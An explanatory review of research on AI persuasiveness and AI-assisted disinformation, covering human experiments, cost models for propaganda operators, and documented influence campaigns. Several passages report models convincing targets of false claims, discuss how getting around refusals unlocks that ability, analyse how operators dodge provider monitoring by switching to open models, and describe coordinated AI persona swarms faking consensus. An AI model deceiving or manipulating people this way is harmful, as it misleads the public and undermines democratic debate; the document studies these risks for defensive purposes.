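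Claude's lead over humans shrank as people became familiar with it. The lead was about 13 points on the first question and fell by a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed it less often afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over humans, though it was better at misleading people.

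These human persuaders were ordinary online workers who wrote 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models against much stronger opponents. The models shifted political attitudes by 5.6 points more than the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the issues with the other debaters and been paid to research them.

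The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The researchers then held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was about as persuasive as debaters who had had extra coaching, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6 points for the difference. It was just as fluent as before, so its usual lead over the debaters can't have come from fluency. The lead probably came from how much information the AI could deliver in a few minutes.

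Participants were poor at noticing when that information was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Advertisements are a more practical comparison than world champions, because campaigns buy advertisements and rarely hire champions to talk to one voter at a time. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, a chat about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition raised support for the policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points across four models. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points.

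For the second issue, opposition to a higher minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The researchers therefore used an earlier experiment with a real campaign advertisement and adjusted its result for differences between the two groups of participants. The advertisement's effect was 5.9 points with the adjustment and 9.7 without it, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

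In the earlier experiment, the same team had found Claude 3.5 no more persuasive than advertisements. Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. They may be right, but they didn't run an older model alongside the new ones, so a difference between the studies could account for part of the change. The chats also delivered far more material than the videos. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The result shows that a chat with a 2025 model is more persuasive than a short video when people sit through both, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the quality of the arguments.

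Instructions changed the ranking of the models. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect and Grok 4 the smallest. But with a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 had the largest effect, at 20.4 points compared with Claude's 17.4. With an instruction to rely on information, GPT-5's effect fell to 11.0 points and Claude's rose to 20.3. The instruction that had worked best in the British experiments thus nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Chen and colleagues also found that heavier use of named sources and numbers wasn't associated with larger changes of opinion, which seems to conflict with the idea that more information always persuades more. But they rated how prominent evidence was in a conversation instead of counting claims, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

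### Different tests, different winners

Changing the test might reorder the models even more than changing the prompt can. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The tests are automated, and in most of them the target is another language model. The tasks range from arguing for an opinion to persuading the target to donate money or accept a false claim.

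Seven models came first on at least one test. The researchers compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged only 0.25 across the eight tests that gave stable results. The tests mostly agreed in placing the smallest models near the bottom. For the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00.

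Refusals caused some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument, but it refused every round of a game that required tricking the target into saying a code word. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused openly, but when told to argue for a false fact, it corrected the fact in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as told, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A model that is very good at deceiving can therefore score low on a test of deception because it usually declines to deceive, and anyone who gets around its refusals can use that ability.

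It is doubtful that language models can stand in for people in persuasion experiments. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. When ordinary language models took the place of the people, their opinions didn't change in the same way. About half of the people hardly changed their opinions. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly returned to their original views. An average effect of 10 points can therefore mean that many people didn't change their minds and a smaller number changed theirs considerably.

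Automated tests agree only weakly with one another, so no single number measures how persuasive a model is, and a ranking of advanced models on one task is a poor guide to their ranking on another. The finding that very small models persuade badly is much more certain. The weak agreement between tests doesn't undermine the randomised experiments on people, which measured real changes in stated opinion.

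### From a paid survey to everyday life

In all of these experiments on people, the researchers put the message in front of the participants. Conversations in the comparison with expert humans lasted a median of 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reproduce without paying people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from the earlier experiment by Chen's team, in which a chatbot was as persuasive per person as a video advertisement, but the cost of getting voters to talk to it made it harder to use at scale.

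The effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British experiments kept between 36% and 42% of the initial change. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This decay matters much more for a campaign to change a country's outlook than for a false story released three days before an election.

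Some experiments have measured actions as well as stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on signing real petitions. In the comparison with experts, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser, than after a neutral chat. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

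These studies tested one side's messages with no opposing messages. The control groups read nothing, watched something unrelated or chatted about a neutral subject. In an election, both sides can use the same models, and their messages will partly cancel out. A campaign gains most when the other side doesn't respond, which is often the case with obscure claims about sanctions or a local official. Goldstein and colleagues measured their large shifts on obscure claims like these.

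Evidence is mixed on whether labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which it didn't, while Noels and colleagues cite a study in which it did.

A message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. Suppose two million people scroll past a post, 5% read it, and it moves those readers by 6 points. A chatbot that moves people by 12 points would need 50,000 conversations to produce the same total change. At 14 minutes each, those conversations would take more than 11,000 hours, and a covert campaign would have to get strangers to spend that time. A company whose chatbot people already consult about politics wouldn't have that problem.

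## Control, reliability and the cost of usable text

Researchers often discard a model's failures before testing its text on people. Kreps and colleagues picked the most convincing of 20 stories, and Spitale and colleagues dropped the tweets in which GPT-3 had ignored their instructions. A misinformation campaign has to pay for the same sorting. An article can pass as human-written and still argue for the wrong candidate, drift off topic or contradict what the same account posted yesterday, so an operator needs to be able to control what the text says nearly every time.

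### The last one percent

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the example of a social media bot whose posts are reliable 99% of the time and incoherent 1% of the time. The bot saves labour, but a person still has to filter its output, because nobody knows in advance which posts will be incoherent. If the bot generates 10,000 posts a day and a person can check 90 an hour, finding the hundred incoherent ones takes about 111 hours of reading, so the operation can grow only as fast as it hires readers.

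OpenAI estimated that 100 pages of GPT-3's text cost a few cents in energy, and readers could barely tell the model's news articles from journalists'. Even so, the threat analysts OpenAI consulted thought that language models might not be worth a large investment for state-backed groups, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models beat existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their content were at a very early stage. OpenAI expected malicious actors to become more interested once models were "sufficiently consistent and steerable", meaning that operators could reliably get the content they wanted.

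### GPT-3 with a human editor

Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested how far a human editor could make up for GPT-3's unreliability. OpenAI gave them access to the model before its public release. Their report, *Truth, Lies and Automation* (2021), rates GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

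| Task | How GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Medium-length stories from a short prompt, such as a headline | Did well, and consistently after further training |
| News articles rewritten with a different slant | Did reasonably well with little oversight, in a small study |
| New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
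| Messages meant to divide particular groups | Credible within minutes with a human editor |
| Messages meant to change opinions on foreign policy | Changed survey answers, with people selecting the messages |

These are the researchers' own summary judgments, not scores on a common scale. Control was weakest in longer texts. According to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), the researchers found that errors became more likely as the text got longer. One article about a protest in Washington referred to "Mayor Trump". An editor can correct that in seconds, but only after reading far enough to find it. Once the team had removed such mistakes, most of their colleagues had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written the article.

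GPT-3 also followed some requests better than others. It stayed on message more reliably when given extreme headlines than neutral ones. When the team wanted articles in the style of particular newspapers, GPT-3 succeeded only 52% of the time for the *New York Times*, according to their own classifier. GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller, did considerably better after further training on examples, which Lohn said took half an hour and a fairly small dataset.

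In the persuasion test, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. (Breaking Defense reported a 50% increase.) The test had no comparison group that read unselected messages, so it doesn't show how much the editors contributed. Goldstein and colleagues later found that improving the prompts and removing off-topic articles added only two or three points to readers' agreement with GPT-3's propaganda. The editors may therefore have contributed more by stopping bad text from going out than by making good text more persuasive.

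CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation but could help them produce far more. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the researchers thought no autonomous system of the time could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election.

### What a usable post costs

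A language model might not save any money if people still have to check everything it writes. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) worked out when it would, by comparing the cost of having people write short posts with the cost of having them check a machine's drafts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 |
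| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5–25 |
| α | How many times faster it is to prompt for and check a draft than to write a post | 2–10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006–0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, after a light edit if necessary | 0–1 |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, and the range for α comes from studies of programmers using AI assistants. A handwritten post costs w/L. A machine draft costs w/(αL) to check and IC to generate, and the operator needs 1/p drafts for each usable post. The machine is cheaper when

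(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

In the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earning $5.47 an hour writes 15 posts an hour, at 36 cents each. Checking a machine-generated draft is six times faster than writing a post, so it costs 6 cents, and running the model adds about 1 cent. A usable post therefore costs a little over 9 cents if three-quarters of the drafts are usable, and 28 cents if a quarter are, which is still cheaper than writing by hand. If only one in ten is usable, the cost rises to 71 cents and human writers are cheaper.

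Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from his ranges and found that a model starts to save money, on average, when about 25% of its drafts are usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). Rearranging the inequality shows where this figure comes from:

p > 1/α + IC·L/w

Averaged over his ranges, the first term is about 0.20 and the second about 0.04, so the break-even point depends mostly on how quickly people can check text. Even if the model were free, about a fifth of its drafts would have to be usable.

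GPT-3 was probably well past that point. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 16 of GPT-3's 18 propaganda articles kept to the intended claim, which Musser treats as an 89% success rate. Keeping to the claim is an easy standard to meet, but Musser's standard for "usable" text was also low.

With 75% of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million out of $4.4 million in writing costs. The 95% interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is realistic for a large state campaign, though only three countries exceeded that number in the data on covert accounts that Twitter released for late 2018 to 2021. Some of those accounts already posted automated text, such as verses from the Quran, and a language model would have saved little on those posts.

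Simple comments were also cheap before chatbots became popular. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. That is much less than Musser's average of 44 cents for a handwritten post. A buyer who only wants generic praise under a video may never have needed a language model. Using a model saves more on posts that must differ from one another and respond to events.

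Musser's model also leaves out improvements in quality. Operators writing in a foreign language often give themselves away with odd idioms or by pasting the same text repeatedly, and a language model helps them avoid both.

### When checking stops paying

As long as a person reads every draft, improvements in reliability save less and less money. In the middle of Musser's ranges, raising the usable share from 25% to 50% saves 14 cents per usable post, and raising it from 50% to 100% saves only 7. Even if every draft were usable, a post would cost 7 cents, of which 6 are the reader's wages. Without the reader, it would cost about 1 cent.

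Whether an operator needs someone to check posts before they go out depends on how much damage a bad post does. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes accounts that researchers identified because the accounts had accidentally posted text revealing that a language model wrote it. An operator can therefore lose an account that took months to build because of one careless post.

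Suppose, purely for illustration, that checking a post costs $0.25 and that an incoherent post exposes the account, at a cost of $20. If a share f of posts are incoherent, publishing without a check costs an average of $20 × f per post. Checking is worthwhile only while

$20 × f > $0.25, or f > 1.25%

At a failure rate of 2%, an unchecked post does 40 cents of damage on average, so the operator should pay 25 cents to check it. At 1%, the expected damage falls to 20 cents, and the operator should publish every post unchecked. For an operator publishing 10,000 posts a day, this changes the cheapest plan from spending $2,500 a day on checkers to employing none and accepting about $2,000 a day in damage.

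Doubling the output requires twice as many readers while the failure rate is above 1.25%. Once the rate falls below that threshold, the total cost changes little, but more output requires only more computing and more accounts. A gradual improvement in reliability can therefore suddenly remove the limit that OpenAI described in 2020.

With these numbers, OpenAI's 99% reliable bot wouldn't need a person to check its posts. At 25 cents a check and a 1% failure rate, paying for checks makes sense only if each failure costs more than $25. An operator using disposable accounts worth 26 cents would almost never check posts, while one protecting a $2,000 account should keep checking until failures fall to about one in 8,000 posts. Musser similarly thought that full automation might already suit campaigns meant only to distract people, because the quality of individual posts matters less in those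 campaigns.

The example assumes that the reader catches every bad post and that each one exposes the account. If only one in ten bad posts exposed the account, the expected damage per failure would be $2 and the threshold would be 12.5%. But one exposed account can lead investigators to others connected with it, which raises the damage and lowers the threshold.

### Instruction tuning, open models and agents

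GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so operators had to find an opening that it would continue in the desired direction. Instruction tuning let them simply ask for the text they wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce responses that the second model scored highly.

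Contractors preferred responses from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given examples to follow. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably. In tasks such as summarising, where all the information should come from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

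This is good evidence that control can improve without larger models, but the requests came mostly from OpenAI's ordinary customers, not propagandists. Most inventions wouldn't expose the account that posted them, but if each one did, a 21% rate of invention would be far too high to publish the text unchecked. By 2024, the best models in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment had perfect average scores for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the requested side.

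Users also gained control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that small models could maintain a stable persona across contexts, and concludes that fully automated production of influence content was already a risk. The same stability might help investigators recognise the accounts. Mistakes still get published. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports that a pro-Russian network of news sites, which probably used open-weight Llama 3 models, left prompts in its published text.

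Falling prices mattered less than better control, at least for short posts. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computing that past campaigns would have needed by dividing them into tasks such as writing posts, and Musser's figures allow a similar estimate in dollars. Ten million posts of 40 tokens each come to 400 million tokens, which would have cost about $24,000 to generate at OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was 30 times cheaper. Even ten times the GPT-4 figure, Musser's allowance for operators running their own hardware, is small compared with $4.4 million for human writers, so later price cuts could save such a campaign very little.

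Agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can take over some of the remaining labour. Musser's human workers chose which posts to answer, wrote the prompts and checked the drafts. He estimated that if people stayed involved, training a new model for $4.6 million instead of adapting an existing one for $600 would pay off only after about 410 million posts. A fully autonomous model would save enough over human writers to recover the $4.6 million after 10.7 million posts.

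*IO Factory* (2026) argues that AI is turning influence campaigns from periodic bursts into persistent systems. It measures their effect on a simulated population, so it illustrates how such a system could run but doesn't show that real people would respond. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) considers a hybrid in which volunteers publish AI-written messages from their own accounts. Once the organisers have built the software, thousands of different messages cost almost nothing to produce. The organisers don't have to buy or maintain fake accounts, but they have to recruit the volunteers.

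### What safeguards add to the bill

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. In Musser's model, refusals lower p, and account closures add to the cost of each draft. If λ is the chance that the company detects misuse in any one draft, and P is the cost of getting back in after a closure, a usable post costs

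(w/(αL) + IC + λP) / p

Refusals have become a substantial obstacle for some requests. When Dementaviciute and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for a false fact, it corrected the fact in 64% of its paragraphs. If a campaign could use the other 36%, that share would still exceed Musser's average break-even point of 25%, but someone would have to read every paragraph. The kind of training that made models controllable can therefore make human readers necessary again. This training protects less against one-sided arguments about policy, which commercial models produced on request in several persuasion experiments.

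Musser assumed that getting around an account closure takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, which costs $6.84 on average. Detecting one draft in 1,000 would then add less than a cent to the cost of each draft. A company whose model produced usable drafts 75% of the time would have to detect about 4% of drafts (95% interval 0.9% to 12%) to make human writers cheaper again.

That calculation assumes that human writers are the only alternative. When a similar open-weight model exists, monitoring can raise a campaign's costs by no more than the cost of switching to that model. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, Musser finds that even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. He also gives an average of $740,000 for a case with a smaller gap in reliability, 70% against 75%, but his formula gives about $100,000 for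 that case with average costs.

*How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's CSET summary for policymakers, suggests that monitoring with a detection rate of roughly 1% per draft may be enough to push operators from commercial services to open models, where the provider can't see the misuse. Small campaigns may stay with the commercial service because adapting and running their own model isn't worth the trouble.

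Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser notes that fake images and videos remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and suspects that operators care more about ease of use than capability. Some operators may give up after a few refusals or a closed account. Musser also speculates that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for having a large staff would have little reason to automate, though he says it isn't clear whether any major propaganda outlet works this way.

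Text is also only part of a campaign's budget. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. If each conversation had the 13-point effect of their first experiment, it would cost roughly $6 to $10. The chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words, which would have cost a few cents even at GPT-4's 2023 prices, so most of the money would go on getting people to talk to it.

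Fake accounts are another expense. The University of Cambridge researchers found that, over the year to July 2025, the phone verification needed to open one cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. In 2021, CSET recommended that defenders concentrate on infrastructure such as fake accounts instead of trying to establish who wrote each text. Making accounts more expensive to replace could also force operators to check more posts. In the checking example, if replacing an exposed account cost $200 instead of $20, the threshold would fall from 1.25% to 0.125%, and an operator whose model failed once in 200 posts would again need someone to read them all.

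## What recorded influence campaigns show

### Large campaigns without language models

Some of the largest online influence campaigns on record took place before a language model could write a usable news story. Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to write its posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the agency had a team of 400 around the 2016 American election and at its height published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, groups and accounts. The posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, though researchers still disagree about their effect. At 15 short posts an hour, the middle of Musser's range, two full-time writers could produce 1,000 a week. The comparison is rough, because the agency also made blogs and images and did much of its work in Russian, but writing English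 posts very likely occupied only a fraction of its staff.

Even less writing went into the 2017 comments to the US Federal Communications Commission on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of them. A 19-year-old student who supported the rule submitted another 7.7 million under made-up names.

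Many of the fakes came from templates in which software swapped one phrase for another. A template with 15 slots and three phrases for each slot yields 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, different comments. The data scientist Jeff Kao found in 2017 that 1.3 million comments against the rule had probably come from a single template. Anyone who compares enough of these comments can see the slots, a clue that a language model would have removed. But the comments only had to be counted, so it hardly mattered whether a reader would have found them convincing.

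### The first traces of language models

A campaign's use of a language model is usually discovered because the operators publish something that reveals it, or because the company running the model finds them in its account records. A Twitter botnet that had been exposed by its own posts by mid-2023 mostly promoted cryptocurrency websites. One of the earliest political cases with a firm date is DC Weekly, a fake American news site that started using a model on September 20, 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on covert campaigns run by its own users.

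Both kinds of evidence begin in 2023, but influence campaigns may have used machine-generated text earlier. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, so careful operators could have used it for almost two years without leaving a trace.

### DC Weekly before and after the switch

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used DC Weekly's switch to generative AI as a natural experiment. The site, whose journalists were invented, belonged to a Russian network that spread false stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story on social media, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Ordinary news filled the rest of the site and made it look real.

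Until September 2023 the operators copied news from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT and the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and often replaced the outlet's name with their own. After that, search engines found no match for the articles' wording. The facts, quotations and pictures still came from articles published elsewhere the same day, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of this change included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The note is good evidence that the operators used a language model but weaker evidence of which one, because models often misidentify themselves. Other notes accidentally left in articles described them as cynical about NATO or favourable to Republicans, presumably because the operators had asked for that slant.

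The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of 94 a day. Daily output after the switch was about 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. They left out the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because counting them would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

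Automatic selection of articles from a wider range of outlets seems a likelier cause of the increase than cheaper writing. The leaked notes show that the model scored source articles for importance as well as rewriting them. The site hadn't been paying for writing before, and copying an article costs less than having a model rewrite it.

To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, which estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of every article:

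H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is 0 for an article entirely about one topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase that the researchers describe as almost a doubling. With natural logarithms, an article split between two topics goes from 0.29 to 0.45 when the smaller topic's share grows from 8.5% to about 17%. Entropy measures how mixed each article is, so it doesn't show how many subjects the site covered. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0.

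A second method gives clearer evidence that the subjects changed. A classifier scored articles from June and October 2023 from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned a given subject. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the average for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, but the scores for guns and crime rose even after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Much of the change may come from using Fox News as a source. The model made Fox News more useful as a source because the model could add the slant the operators wanted.

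The researchers surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. People agreed more with an article's main point after reading it, whichever period it came from. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, with an implied margin of error of about 3.6 points. Human writers at other outlets had produced the copied articles, so the survey nearly repeats Goldstein and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with real propaganda, and the result is similar.

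The model's clearest effect was to hide where DC Weekly's articles came from. Before the switch, anyone could find the original by pasting a sentence into a search engine, but afterwards that search found nothing. The story that reached Congress, however, was one the network had carefully made up, and the rewritten news served as a backdrop for such stories. Wack and colleagues didn't measure how many people read either kind of article.

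### OpenAI's reports from 2024 to mid-2026

OpenAI can see what its users ask for, and its investigators trace some of the resulting posts. They rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later a principal investigator at OpenAI, published with Brookings in 2020. The scale measures where a campaign's stories spread, but not how many people believe them. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and within its own accounts. A Category 3 campaign appears on several platforms and has reached some real communities. A campaign reaches Category 4 when established media pick it up, Category 5 when prominent people amplify it, and Category 6 when there is a policy response or a call to violence.

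| Published | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Comments, articles, translation, fake biographies | 2 at most |
| June 2026 | False claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked | Social media posts | 1 |
| August 2026 | Russian campaign around a fake institute | Promotional posts and replies | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports, some forged material | 5 |
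| October 2026 | Iranian articles under false names | Polishing articles, pitches to editors | 4 |
| October 2026 | Iranian social media comments | Writing comments in batches | 2 |

The campaigns of May 2024 already used models for most of the tasks researchers had worried about. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reports that the Russian operation Doppelganger turned news articles into Facebook posts and that the Israeli company STOIC generated articles and comments for several platforms. The operators could produce more text with fewer errors, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that they hadn't gained significant traction with real people. That August, OpenAI (2024) banned accounts from Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that had generated commentary on both sides of the American presidential race.

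Later reports describe more campaigns and a wider range of tasks, but not much more success. In three months of 2025, OpenAI disrupted ten malicious operations of various kinds, four of them probably Chinese, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms. Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. OpenAI found that the results depended more on the reach of the network's accounts than on the generated text, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

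Some operators use little of the fluency available to them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign of Russian from the posts promoting the site. Yet 34 of the 36 site articles that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. Another text called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, a mistake that a recent chatbot would have avoided. Most of the promotional posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

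### The Russian and Iranian bans of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two campaigns that had reached further. The Russian campaign operated in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that they wrote much of its published research themselves.

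The operators used ChatGPT to create supposedly leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied this, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). Other false claims were about Ecuadorians being recruited to fight for Ukraine.

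The Category 5 rating came from a different trick. The operators reported posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused.

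This campaign is weak evidence that fluent text makes propaganda effective, even though OpenAI has given it its highest rating so far. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to generate fakes. A forged letter to a school is a page of official Spanish that a competent forger could have written in 1990. The campaign succeeded by impersonating an authority that schools trusted and by exploiting an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

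Fluency probably mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

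The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at a rate of six or seven a month, and one good English-speaking journalist could have written them all. The gain from machine-generated text was in quality, and it went to people who apparently had no such journalist. Some of the outlets were easy to publish in, though. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication. Publication also didn't guarantee readers, and Johnson reported that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

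The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew little attention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports a rating of Category 2 for the comments and Category 4 for the articles. The operators and the company's models were the same in both cases, so the difference in ratings probably came from where the text appeared. New accounts posting comments have to find an audience, which an article gets from the outlet that accepts it.

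### Supply, demand and distribution

That comparison fits an argument Simon, Altay and Mercier made in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before most of these campaigns came to light. They were replying to predictions that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to individuals. On quantity, they argued that the internet already holds far more misinformation than people want. Most people see little of it, and a small, strongly partisan group who seek it out account for much of the consumption. On quality, they argued that producers could already have made better fakes but mostly hadn't, because crude ones satisfied their audience. On tailoring, they argued that a language model doesn't supply the personal data or the means of reaching each person that tailored messages require.

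If 10,000 people each read 20 hyperpartisan articles a week from a supply of 1,000, each article gets 200 readings on average. If a model raises the supply to 2,400, as it might have done at DC Weekly's rate of growth, the average falls to about 83, but the readers see no more misinformation than before. The extra supply matters only if it attracts new readers or meets a demand that existing articles didn't, such as for news in a language the propagandists couldn't write.

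The low ratings in OpenAI's reports and the limited response to the Burke Institute support this argument. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) similarly found that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections. But the argument treats the quality of text and its distribution as separate constraints, and the Iranian articles show that they are connected when an editor chooses what to publish. Better English got the operators into outlets that already had readers. The argument therefore works best for comments and new websites, where text appears unchecked and has no waiting audience.

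### Coordinated AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues raised a different concern in a January 2026 *Science* article on what they call malicious AI swarms. These are groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal, and adjust their behaviour in response to people. Schroeder and colleagues consider fake consensus the main danger. People judge what is normal or acceptable partly by what others around them seem to think, so a few hundred invented neighbours could shift a community's opinion even if none of them posted a falsehood.

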